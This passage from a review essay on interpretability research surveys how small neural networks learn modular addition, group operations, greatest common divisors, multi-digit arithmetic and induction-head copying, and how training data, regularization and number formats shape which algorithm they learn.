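Nanda and colleagues checked for the readable circuit separately, rather than inferring it from generalization, which is easy to measure. They measured how far the network's codes for the input numbers concentrate on a few frequencies, on a scale from 0 (spread evenly) to nearly 1 (a single frequency). They also measured the fraction of the variance in the output scores that a sum of cosines could explain.

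| Training with p = 113 | Accuracy | Concentration on few frequencies | Output variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, 40% of sums | over 99.95% | 0.76 | 94.9% |
| Weight decay, 50% | over 99.95% | 0.75 | 91.2% |
| Weight decay, 60% | over 99.95% | 0.79 | 96.4% |
| Weight decay, 70% | over 99.95% | 0.80 | 99.0% |
| Weight decay, 80% | over 99.95% | 0.62 | 63.9% |
| Weight decay, 90% | over 99.95% | 0.79 | 98.6% |
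| Dropout at 0.5 (three runs) | over 99.95% | 0.20–0.26 | 86.1–89.4% |
| Dropout at 0.2 (three runs) | about 99.6% | 0.19–0.20 | 71.3–74.2% |

Dropout, another form of regularization, switches off neurons at random during training. At a rate of 0.5, it produced networks just as accurate as those trained with weight decay, but the dropout networks spread their number codes over many more frequencies. The researchers suggest that dropout requires redundancy, and that these networks may also have needed more training. A trainer who looked only at accuracy would not see that the dropout networks are noticeably harder to describe.

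Once there was enough data to generalize, adding more did not steadily make the algorithm cleaner either. The network trained on 80% of the sums fits the cosine account much worse than those trained on the next smaller and next larger shares in the table. Only one network was trained per share, so this may be due to chance in its starting weights.

A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to zero, never led to grokking. This is the reverse of the polynomial example, where counting non-zero coefficients selected the simple rule and weight decay did not. Nanda and colleagues' explanation is that the Fourier algorithm uses few frequencies but spreads each over many neurons, so a penalty that favours few active neurons works against it. They tried only three strengths of the penalty, with three runs each, so a weaker penalty might have succeeded.

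Weight decay can also affect the form of the solution more directly. Muşat (2024), in *Clustering and Alignment*, gave a tiny network only two numbers to represent each input, so each representation could be plotted as a point. None of 100 runs arranged the points in a circle at the lowest of four weight-decay settings, while 18 did at the highest. The circular networks were more accurate on average, but even with strong weight decay most runs produced grids or imperfect grids. Circles can also support a second method of addition, the "pizza" algorithm.

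### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues did their famous million-step run without weight decay to show how late generalization can begin. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent itself weakly favours efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to this effect.

Nanda and colleagues' networks, however, never generalized without some form of regularization. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) suggests that rounding error may be the reason. A network turns its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. When the right answer's score is far above the rest, the computer can round its probability to exactly 1, and that example then has no further effect on the weights. With a modified softmax that avoids this problem, networks grokked on the usual tasks without any regularization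 and without the usual rapid fall in their weights. Grokking therefore does not require shrinking weights, but the ungrokking experiments are good evidence that shrinking weights favour the general rule when they do occur.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) offer another explanation in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They propose that a network first fits its examples with the more or less random features it started with (lazy training), and only later learns features that suit the task (the rich phase). *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses the second phase as a slow drift among solutions that already fit the data, and notes that the change tends to come later and less sharply without weight decay. This account is mostly about timing and is compatible with circuit efficiency, which concerns where the drift ends. How the two fit together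 remains unsettled, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between weight size and late generalization as unclear.

A late jump is also weak evidence that a model contains a circuit to find. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) produced a late jump in linear regression, which has no hidden layers. They also induced grokking on algorithmic tasks by adding irrelevant inputs.

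### The cost in training time

In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the network took ten times as long to learn the readable algorithm as to memorise the examples. Smaller training sets make this delay much longer. Power and colleagues found that, when training on between 25% and 30% of the data, each percentage point less increased the typical time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, cutting the share from 30% to 25% makes generalising take five to eight times as long.

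The simplest remedy for grokking is more data, if more is available. Another is to start with smaller weights. When Liu and colleagues did this and then held the overall size of the weights constant, accuracy on training and held-out sums rose almost together. *Position* (2025) likewise attributes grokking to a poor starting point, which smaller initial weights or scaled-down outputs can correct.

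Other work changes the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) reports high accuracy on modular addition and multiplication after only a few epochs. *Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026) compares two optimizers that fit the training sums at almost the same step but generalize at different times. It uses only one run for each value of p.

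These comparisons measure speed and accuracy, and the dropout networks show why that isn't enough. A faster method could reach a general solution that is harder to interpret. *Grokking Can Be Steered*, from November 2026, treats the learning rule as a way to select the solution, and its set-up includes measurements of the circuit as well as accuracy. Ablations like those of Nanda and colleagues would be a sensible check on any method meant to shorten the delay before generalisation.

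### Language-model pretraining

There is much less evidence about grokking in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. As of 2022, Liu and colleagues had seen no clear sign of it in large language models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) addresses the problem of monitoring the change from memorization to generalization without a test set. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that much longer training on the same text might partly make up for the shortage of new text, but this extrapolates from small tasks such as modular addition.

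The effect will probably be less dramatic in language models, because grokking depends on seeing the same limited set of examples repeatedly. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add five-digit numbers using new examples at every step, the training and test losses fell together. When they restricted it to 700 examples, grokking returned. Training on text that a model sees only once is closer to using new examples at every step.

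Varma and colleagues add that a language model needs many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, which probably differ widely in efficiency and speed of learning. A sharp jump requires a clear gap between memorising and the general rule, with no circuits in between. A language model might instead replace stored answers with rules a few at a time, with no visible jump in its overall loss. Weight decay and the choice of data could still influence which rules it learns, but researchers would have to find each circuit before they could measure its growth. Even the circuit for modular addition took a lot of manual work to find.

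## Different circuits for the same addition

Networks can learn different algorithms for the same simple task, even with plenty of examples. Nanda and colleagues' networks all learned to add by rotation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on 80% of the sums modulo 59, varying the architecture but not the task. Some networks used rotation, which they called the clock algorithm. Others were just as accurate but used a different procedure, the pizza algorithm.

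### Averaging instead of rotating

Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on a circle. The clock algorithm then adds the two angles, while the pizza algorithm averages the two points to get their midpoint, which is usually inside the circle.

On a clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 2. 12 and 4 also add up to 4, and their midpoint lies in the same direction but nearer the centre. 10 and 6 add up to 16, which is 4 on the clock, but their midpoint lies towards 8, directly opposite 2. Doubling either direction gives 4, since twice 8 is also 16. A network can do this doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, where t is the angle of the midpoint. Neurons that zero negative values can easily compute absolute values.

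For a candidate answer c, the scores at one frequency are:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.87 for 1 and 3, 0.5 for 12 and 4, and zero for 11 and 5, whose midpoint is the centre and so has no direction to double. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three circles. A clock network with three circles got everything right.

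They used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart:

- **Gradient symmetricity** compares how a score responds to small changes in the codes for a and b. A network that averages the codes first responds equally to both, so its symmetricity should be close to 1. The example pizza network had 0.99 and the clock network 0.33.
- **Distance irrelevance** is the spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. A low value means that the score depends on the difference, as the pizza formula predicts. The two networks had 0.17 and 0.85.

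Checking how well a formula fits the outputs is less reliable. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that each algorithm's formulas explained 81% of the variance in artificial scores generated from the other algorithm.

### Which settings favour which algorithm

Attention was the main factor in which algorithm a network learned. Zhong and colleagues blended the normal attention pattern with a constant one in which every token gets the same weight. Networks with mostly normal attention tended to learn the clock, while those with mostly constant attention tended to learn the pizza. They attribute this to attention's ability to multiply two inputs, which the clock requires, whereas the pizza needs only sums and absolute values. Wider networks were more likely to learn the pizza, presumably because widening strengthens the linear layers more than the attention. At a width of 1,024, they obtained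 a pizza network even with fully normal attention, though only after several tries.

Changing the learning rule had no such effect in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, where distance irrelevance stayed between 0.976 and 0.990 for every rule and every random start.

The change from pizza to clock was fairly sharp but continuous, so Zhong and colleagues think some networks near the boundary are hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas. Many networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on held-out sums passed a strict test for circular number codes, and with two to four layers, only 6% to 12% did. The others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the team did not work out how these networks add.

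### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders after dividing by 7 and by 13 together determine any whole number from 0 to 90. For example, the numbers that leave remainder 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave remainder 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 in both lists is 10.

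Such a list is called a coset, and a neuron with a wave-like response can pick one out. Modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds equally to all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. Modulo 67, which is prime, there are no exact repeats, but a neuron with frequency 11 still responds almost equally to 0, 6 and 12, and its response weakens further along the sequence. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to one such set, and the right answer is the only number near the middle of all of them.

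They also proved how many frequencies are enough. If a network uses m random frequencies for addition modulo n, its highest possible score is m. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every other by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Six frequencies give a 90% chance of a lead above 10% of the top score when n = 113, and eight are enough when n = 1,130.

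The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of n. The researchers could also replace first-layer neurons with simple waves across many architectures and training settings without lowering accuracy. The most specific evidence comes from addition modulo 66, where every architecture favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, which neither the clock nor the pizza formula would lead us to expect.

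However, this unification works by leaving out how a network computes its waves, and McCracken and colleagues accept that it can do so with either a clock or a pizza circuit. The small number of frequencies also has an exception. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned number codes used all n/2 frequencies, and the team does not know why adding either learned codes or another layer reduced this to a handful.

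Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that clock and pizza transformers use equivalent representations. They grouped neurons by frequency and plotted the signals reaching each group. The points formed the pizza's disc of midpoints, even in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Across hundreds of new networks, neurons in both architectures usually responded most strongly when a and b were nearly equal. The architectures differed by only about 0.03 in this respect, on a measure that is zero for identical distributions. But they differed by 0.78 in gradient symmetricity, which the researchers class as a very strong difference. The networks therefore seem to share much of their geometry but respond differently to changes in their inputs.

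Whether this counts as one algorithm depends on what the explanation is for. The shared account is enough to predict that a network will use a few frequencies, but to predict which sums the network will be least confident about, we need to know how strongly its scores depend on a − b.

In their account of the pizza algorithm, Zhong and colleagues checked the MLP layer's output for every input and established that the layer doubles the direction, but they did not explain how its neurons do so. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains this by treating the layer as a form of numerical integration, in which each neuron supplies one term of a sum that approximates an integral.

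### Subtraction, multiplication and polynomials

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) kept the architecture fixed and changed the arithmetic operation. They trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, usually using 30% of the input pairs. To compare what the networks had learned, they moved parts of a trained network into a new one and froze them.

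Networks learned subtraction faster when given frozen number codes from addition, and vice versa. The rest of a subtraction network did not transfer to any basic operation, including subtraction. Furuta and colleagues take the failed transfers as a sign that addition and subtraction use different algorithms. But since the layers could not be reused even for subtraction, the failures may only mean that the layers depend on the exact codes they were trained with.

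Networks learned polynomials such as (a + b)² and (a + b)³ fairly easily and represented them with few frequencies. For a² + ab + b², which does not factorise in this way, they needed 80% of the pairs, and no sparse pattern appeared.

The other tasks in the training data can affect which circuit a network learns for a given task. When a network learned addition, subtraction and multiplication together, its output patterns for addition and subtraction matched, whereas they differed in networks trained on one operation. The network also needed more than 30% of the pairs to learn all three operations together, although 30% was enough for each alone. By contrast, networks generalized better on a² + ab + b² with only 30% of its pairs when the training data also included a² + b² and (a + b)².

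*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that multiplication seemed the least readable of the basic operations because listing the numbers in the wrong order made its networks appear to use all frequencies about equally. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except zero is a power of 3, and multiplying two of these numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5.

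Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113, where the nonzero numbers can also be written as powers of 3. With the numbers in their usual order, none of the network's 512 neurons had a single clear frequency. With the same numbers sorted by exponent, 496 neurons had one, and the number codes used only four main frequencies. The mechanism appeared in about 80% of random starts. The evidence comes from patterns in weights and activations, without ablations, but it is a clear example of how a network can look unreadable because the researcher is using the wrong coordinates.

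### A dispute about shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations in which each can be undone and any two combine into another in the set. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, but unlike in addition, the order of two shuffles affects the result. Two teams studied the same kind of network, trained to combine such shuffles, and explained it differently.

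Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, so that combining shuffles becomes multiplying matrices. For shuffles a and b, the score of a candidate c is

trace(M(a) M(b) M(c)⁻¹)

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. If c is right, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the highest trace. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and this becomes twice the clock score. There are several basic systems of matrices, known as irreducible representations. In the main network, two of them explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Keeping only that part cut the test loss by 70%.

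Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, looked at individual neurons and found that almost all of them took only a few distinct input values, one for each coset. Suppose the first shuffle moves card 5 to place i, and the second moves whatever is in place j to place 1. Together they bring card 5 to place 1 exactly when i = j. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers:

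| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of i | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Contribution of j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The total is zero only when the places match. The neuron outputs zero for negative totals, so a second neuron with the signs reversed detects the mismatches that the first one misses. With a check for each of the 25 combinations of card and place, the network can identify the whole shuffle.

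Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the matrices and the cosets are two aspects of the same structure, a link that both teams had overlooked. The matrices move a finite set of points onto one another, as turning or reflecting a tetrahedron swaps its corners. A neuron measures how far one of these points lies along a fixed direction, so it can take at most as many values as there are points.

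To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to calculate a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, but a poor explanation gives a useless minimum, such as zero. For shuffles of five cards, the program ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The team could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. A high minimum strongly supports the combined explanation, although it does not rule out others that would also give a high minimum. For the remaining 55% of networks, the explanation may be incomplete, or the calculated minimum may be too far below the true accuracy.

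*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) also describes the two accounts as unified. McCracken and colleagues had treated the coset result as a refutation of the matrix account, a conclusion that now looks too strong. Their conjecture that approximate cosets explain networks trained on any group remains untested for most groups between modular addition and full sets of shuffles.

Chughtai and colleagues found that which representations a network learned, and in what order, varied with its random initialization. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still find out which ones a network uses only after training it. So even a clean, well-sampled task can narrow the candidates to a family of algorithms without determining which one a network will learn.

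### Arithmetic in language models

Language models see sums mixed in with other text, so their training puts much less direct pressure on them to learn one tidy procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) found that models do simple sums with many partial heuristics rather than a single algorithm. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found trigonometric number features like those in the small networks. The two findings could be compatible, because a neuron that reads a trigonometric feature with period 10, for example, could act as a heuristic for the last digit.

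A newer result suggests more unity than the heuristics do. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The model reuses one base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and 24-hour times, instead of a separate circuit for each cycle. The mechanism consists of circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers but not a 12-month year or a 7-day week. This reuse gives some reason to expect the model to answer new addition-like questions correctly, provided it keeps using the mechanism for them.

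## How numbers are written and sampled: common divisors and long sums

The modular-addition networks received each number as a single symbol. When numbers are written in digits instead, the base affects which rules are easier for a network to find. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) used this effect to infer from small transformers' answers alone what they had learned.

### A list of divisors

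The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest whole number that divides both. Charton trained four-layer transformers to find it for random pairs of numbers up to a million, written in a chosen number base. The training pairs were always new, so memorising them helped little.

A model using base 10 gave the correct greatest common divisor for 84.7% of random pairs. Always answering 1 would score 61%, because the chance that a random pair has greatest common divisor k is about 6/(π²k²). Charton therefore ran a second test in which every divisor from 1 to 100 was equally common, and the model got 13 of the 100 divisors right.

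Its wrong answers were as regular as its right ones. Three rules covered nearly all of them:

1. Pairs with the same greatest common divisor get the same answer.
2. The divisors that the model gets right form a list, and each is a product of primes that divide the base.
3. The answer to any pair is the largest number on the list that divides both inputs.

In base 10, the list contains every product of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25, which gives 13 numbers up to 100.

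The greatest common divisor of 30 and 45 is 15. In base 10, their last digits show that both are multiples of 5, but the last digit doesn't show whether a number is a multiple of 3, so the model answers 5. In base 2, the numbers are 11110 and 101101. The second is odd, so the model answers 1. In base 30, the last digits are 0 and 15, which are both multiples of 15, so the model correctly answers 15.

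The rules also predict the accuracy on random pairs. In base 10 the model should be right whenever the greatest common divisor has no prime factors except 2 and 5, which happens with probability

(6/π²) × (4/3) × (25/24) = 84.4%

The appendix to the paper gives 88.6%, from a formula that combines the two primes incorrectly, so the rules fit better than Charton reports.

The best base was 420, which is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7. It gave 38 correct divisors and 96.8% accuracy. Base 31 gave only two correct divisors, 1 and 31, and was just as easy to explain. In some large bases, the list of correct divisors later grew to include small primes that do not divide the base. With base 1000, the loss was flat for about 100 epochs (of 300,000 examples each), and then the model learned 3 within a few epochs. This jump resembles grokking, but no examples were repeated. The model then learned multiples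 of 3, and the list grew from 13 numbers to 22.

### Balanced answers

When operands are drawn evenly up to a million, 90% of them are above 100,000, so training almost never includes a pair like 6 and 9. Charton made one-digit numbers as common as six-digit ones in training and kept the tests as they were. He also made large divisors more common, with the frequency of a divisor k proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k².

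| Operands in training | Frequency of answer k | Correct divisors, base 10 | Correct divisors, best base | Do the rules hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1/k² | 13 | 38 | Yes |
| Small numbers as common as large | 1/k² | 48 | 73 | Yes |
| Small numbers as common as large | 1/k | 65 | 91 | Yes |
| Even | Equal for all k up to 100 | 17 | 99 | Partly, then no |

In the second and third rows, the list includes small primes as well as divisors of the base. With the new operands, the base-10 model learned the divisor 3 by epoch 25, and from then on the rules predict the right answer, 15, for 30 and 45. Up to this point, better sampling improved the model and kept it interpretable.

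By contrast, making all divisors equally common in training made the model's answers unstable. A base-10 model that has not learned 3 or 7 cannot distinguish pairs with divisor 1 from pairs with divisors such as 3, 7 or 9, so it gives them all the same answer. That answer is normally 1, by far the most common divisor in the group. When all divisors are equally common, no member of the group is a better guess than another. In one run, the answer for this group was 1 at one epoch, a near-even split between 11 and 19 at the next, and 73 at the one after. Accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% and then to 4%, although the groups had not changed.

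A person could still describe that model by its groups, but with base 1000 this description failed too. By epoch 400 the base-1000 model gave 18 different answers to pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1, and the rules no longer held. Yet by epoch 740 it got 95 of the 100 divisors right, more than any of the readable models.

Whether this model was more skilful depends on the test. It was right for only 43% of pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1, 74% of those with divisor 2 and 85% of those with divisor 3. These make up 83% of random pairs, so its accuracy on random pairs could not have been much above 60%, about the same as always answering 1. The readable base-1000 model with 91 correct divisors scored 97.9%, so it is the better model for ordinary pairs. Handling rare divisors better would mean giving up the simple explanation.

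Including a small share of balanced training examples can be harmless. When 5% of the examples were balanced, a base-30 model learned 27 divisors in 175 epochs instead of 660, although this did not help with larger bases.

### An explanation from outputs

Charton describes the learned algorithm as a sieve, which splits the pairs into finer groups each time the model learns a new prime. Charton inferred this from the model's outputs, without examining its weights or activations. A network could follow the three rules exactly by checking each number on its list in turn, or by finding the highest shared power of each prime separately and multiplying the results. Networks without attention also gave broadly similar results, which suggests that the rules come mainly from the notation and the data.

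A later study makes the gap between rules and mechanism clearer. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained transformers on a calculation with two loops. The calculation starts from an odd number n and replaces n with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halves it until it is odd again. Starting from 7, the steps give 11, 17, 26 and 13. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. In most odd bases, the majority of errors were exactly 2, 4, 8 or another small power of two times the right answer, as if the model had done the arithmetic correctly but stopped halving too soon.

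The last binary digits of n determine how many times each loop runs, and in every base the models learned binary endings one group at a time. But when Charton and Narayanan trained similar models only to convert numbers from one base to another, just 8 of 108 reached 98% accuracy, and most scored below 0.2%. They call it a mystery how the odd-base models recognize binary endings. Charton and Narayanan's rules predict most outputs, right and wrong, but don't explain how the network produces them.

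Rebalancing also worked much worse here. Making long first loops more common in training reduced accuracy in base 9 from 82.8% to 0.3% or less, and in the other odd bases to nearly zero. Accuracy improved slightly in some even bases. A sampling scheme that helps with one arithmetic task may therefore greatly reduce accuracy on another.

### Writing the answer backwards

Digit order matters as well as the base. A language model writes its answer from left to right, but people add from right to left. To write the first digit of 381 + 619 = 1000, a model must already have carried a 1 through every column.

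In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 10.6 million parameters on three-digit sums. It reached 87.18% accuracy with answers in the usual order and 99.97% with answers reversed (128 + 367 = 594 instead of 495). In reversed order, each new digit depends only on two input digits and a carry. The reversed examples also had a marker at each end that the plain ones lacked, so the comparison mixes two changes. However, *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) padded all numbers to a fixed length and still found faster learning with reversed answers on three-digit sums.

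Writing out intermediate steps further reduced the number of examples the model needed. It reached perfect accuracy with about 2,000 examples when each one listed the digit sums and carries, and with about 1,000 when each one included a more detailed worked solution, compared with more than 4,000 in the reversed format. Each worked solution is much longer, though, so using fewer examples may not reduce the total amount of training text.

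The written steps may not match the algorithm the model uses. Lee and colleagues replaced the digit sums and carries in the training examples with random ones but left the final answers correct. The model needed more examples but still reached full accuracy, so it must have been able to find the answer without relying on the steps it wrote. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found a similar mismatch during learning. Written steps cut training from about 60,000 iterations to between 1,000 and 10,000, but the models still did not learn the digits in the right-to-left order of the school method.

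These formats did not produce a general method of addition either. Lee and colleagues' models performed poorly on numbers longer than those in training, and even on a single length omitted from within the training range.

### Short programs for transformers

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) tried to predict when a transformer will handle longer inputs than it was trained on. They started from RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. A RASP program can apply a function to each token separately, or let each token select earlier tokens and combine their values, as attention does. It cannot contain loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

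RASP-L, the "learnable" version of RASP, removes operations that a transformer could carry out in principle but that are hard for it to learn for all input lengths. Numbers must be small integers. A program can compare two positions or move one step forwards or backwards, but cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

Their conjecture is that a transformer trained until it performs almost perfectly on its training distribution will probably generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

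- One transformer can solve the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program describes the solution.
- The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on them.

The third condition resembles the diversity hypothesis from CoinRun but is more precise, because it uses program length instead of a person's judgement of what is general. In a counting task, for example, models trained on sequences of many lengths up to 50 were nearly perfect at length 100, but models trained on a single length did not generalize at all.

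Ordinary addition has no known short program in RASP-L, since the model has to work out which digits belong together from their positions. Zhou and colleagues added a letter to each digit and reversed the answer:

before: 54 + 37 = 91

after: a5 b4 + a3 b7 = b1 a9

Attention can now match digits by their letters. The carry is also easy to recover, because a column produces one exactly when its two input digits add up to more than the digit written below them. Here 4 + 7 is more than 1, so the column carries a 1 and the next digit is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9.

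In the original format, accuracy was no better than chance on sums five or more tokens longer than those in training. In the new format, most runs trained on numbers of more than 40 digits were perfect on 50-digit sums, even with the longest possible chain of carries. When the format kept the letters but didn't reverse the digits, the models failed on those long chains. Training on an equal share of sums with each chain length fixed much of this problem, so better sampling could partly make up for a harder format.

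Written steps also helped with parity, the question of whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Without them, models did not generalize to longer strings. When the model wrote down a running answer after each 1, every run trained on lengths up to 40 was perfect at length 50. But written steps can also hurt generalization, even when they look natural to a person. When the task was to find the most common item in a list, models generalized worse with written steps than without them. The conjecture predicted this, because the steps required a longer program.

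### From conjecture to theorem

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) formalised much of the conjecture. Their language, an extension of C-RASP, allows counting and limited use of position. They considered an idealised learner that chooses among transformers that are right on all inputs up to half the maximum length. It picks one that is nearly the simplest, as measured by a specific penalty. If a program in their language solves the task, this learner is eventually right up to the full length. They also proved that ordinary addition and copying arbitrary strings are outside the class of tasks this guarantee covers.

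In experiments on 17 simple formal languages, transformers were trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on strings of 101 to 150. They generalized on the 13 languages for which a program exists and failed on the other four. A transformer can in principle represent all 17, so the theory predicts a difference that representational ability alone would not.

The guarantee does not cover ordinary training or specify how long the training examples must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive one known, but notes that no general method can calculate the required length for every program. The architecture also affects length generalization. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) improved it on addition, copying and parity by letting a transformer repeat its layers as many times as the problem requires,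 which removes the ban on loops.

Zhou and colleagues found some evidence that a network trained on the counting task contains the short program, but they left open whether this holds for other tasks. The conjecture is therefore a guide to which formats will generalize, and each program is a candidate explanation of the network that someone would still have to check against the weights.

### Sums with many terms

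Modular addition becomes much harder with more than two numbers. Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024), in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, trained transformers to add 16 numbers modulo 257. Accuracy was about 1% when all 16 numbers in the training examples were drawn at random. Adding training examples with many zeros raised accuracy to 99.8% on the same fully random test. The best mixture was mostly harder sums, with some easy ones throughout training.

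The team's best set-up needed far less data than standard sampling. For 15 terms modulo 3,329, it reached their target with 1.3 million examples, while standard sampling needed 51.1 million. With 18 terms, it needed 1.75 million, and standard sampling never reached the target. The method still achieved 96.1% accuracy with 128 terms modulo 257.

The models learned sums with many zeros first. These sums seem to help because only a few of their terms vary, so the model can learn the effect of those terms before it has to combine many. The original idea was that they help because they pass the modulus fewer times. A further test counts against this: replacing the zeros with another fixed number, such as 160, worked just as well, although thirty 160s already pass the modulus of 257 eighteen times.

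The altered loss addresses a different problem. The network gives its answer as a point (x, y), and the right answers lie on a circle of radius 1. If it cannot yet tell the inputs apart, the single guess with the lowest average squared error is the centre, which points towards no answer. Saxena and colleagues added the penalty

α(r² + 1/r²), where r² = x² + y²

which is lowest on the circle and grows without limit near the centre. For plain sums it hardly mattered, with 99.8% accuracy with the penalty and 99.9% without it on the 16-term task. It did matter when the model had to discover which 6 of 64 numbers to add. With the penalty, 15% to 20% of runs led to the hidden selection, and without it none did. For plain sums, then, nearly all the credit belongs to the sampling.

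These accuracies also include answers that are off by up to 0.5% of the modulus. That allows an error of at most 1 for a modulus of 257, but up to 4,871 for the largest modulus, 974,269. A network could do well on this test with approximate angles and no exact rule for addition.

Saxena and colleagues plotted the networks' outputs but did not look for circuits. Finding circles inside these networks would mean less than it did for Nanda and colleagues, because the inputs and outputs were already points on a circle. A more useful test would be to ablate the parts that handle individual terms and see whether the network adds the terms one after another, in groups, or all at once.

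## Copying and in-context prediction: how much variety changes the algorithm

The arithmetic networks had to learn fixed rules, but a language model must also pick up patterns from the text it is given. If a story has introduced a Mrs Abernathy, "Abernathy" probably follows the next "Mrs", even if that name never appeared in training.

Transformers often make such predictions with an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. This normally takes two layers. A head in the first layer copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position of "Abernathy" also records that "Mrs" came just before it. At the second "Mrs", the induction head finds the position with this record and copies its token, "Abernathy", to the output. The distance back to the name makes no difference. Because the procedure is easy to state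 and recognise, it is a good test of whether the choice of training data can make a model learn a readable algorithm.

### A shortcut that never fails in training

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a copying task that a network can solve in two ways. Each sequence has the form

ℓ random tokens, trigger, answer, ℓ random tokens, trigger

and the network must repeat the answer. The gap ℓ differs between sequences, but the two gaps within a training sequence are always equal. The second trigger is therefore at position 2ℓ + 3 and the answer at position ℓ + 2, exactly in the middle. A network can use an induction head, or it can ignore the trigger and copy whatever is halfway along. With a gap of 3, this positional shortcut means that position 9 copies from position 5.

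Both methods predict the training data perfectly and differ only when the gaps are unequal. With one random token before the first trigger and five after the answer, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is now at position 3. An induction head still copies the answer, while the shortcut copies a random token from position 5.

Kawata and colleagues measure the variety of the gaps with a ratio:

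R = largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ, divided by the sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all gaps

where q(ℓ) is the share of training sequences with gap ℓ. If there is only one gap, R is 1. If the gaps from 10 to 19 are equally common, the largest value belongs to gap 10, and R is 1/10 divided by (1/10 + 1/11 + … + 1/19), or about 0.14. For gaps from 50 to 59, it is about 0.11. Ten gaps can never bring R below 0.1, because the largest of ten numbers is at least a tenth of their sum.

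For a simplified transformer, they proved that R determines which method the network learns. The result has two thresholds, both of order 1/n, where n is the number of different trigger tokens. If R is below the lower threshold, the trained network copies correctly for every combination of gaps that fits into the maximum length. If R is above the upper threshold, it fails on some of them. The theorem does not give the exact thresholds or cover values between them. Still, it is more precise than the diversity hypothesis from CoinRun, since a trainer can calculate R before training.

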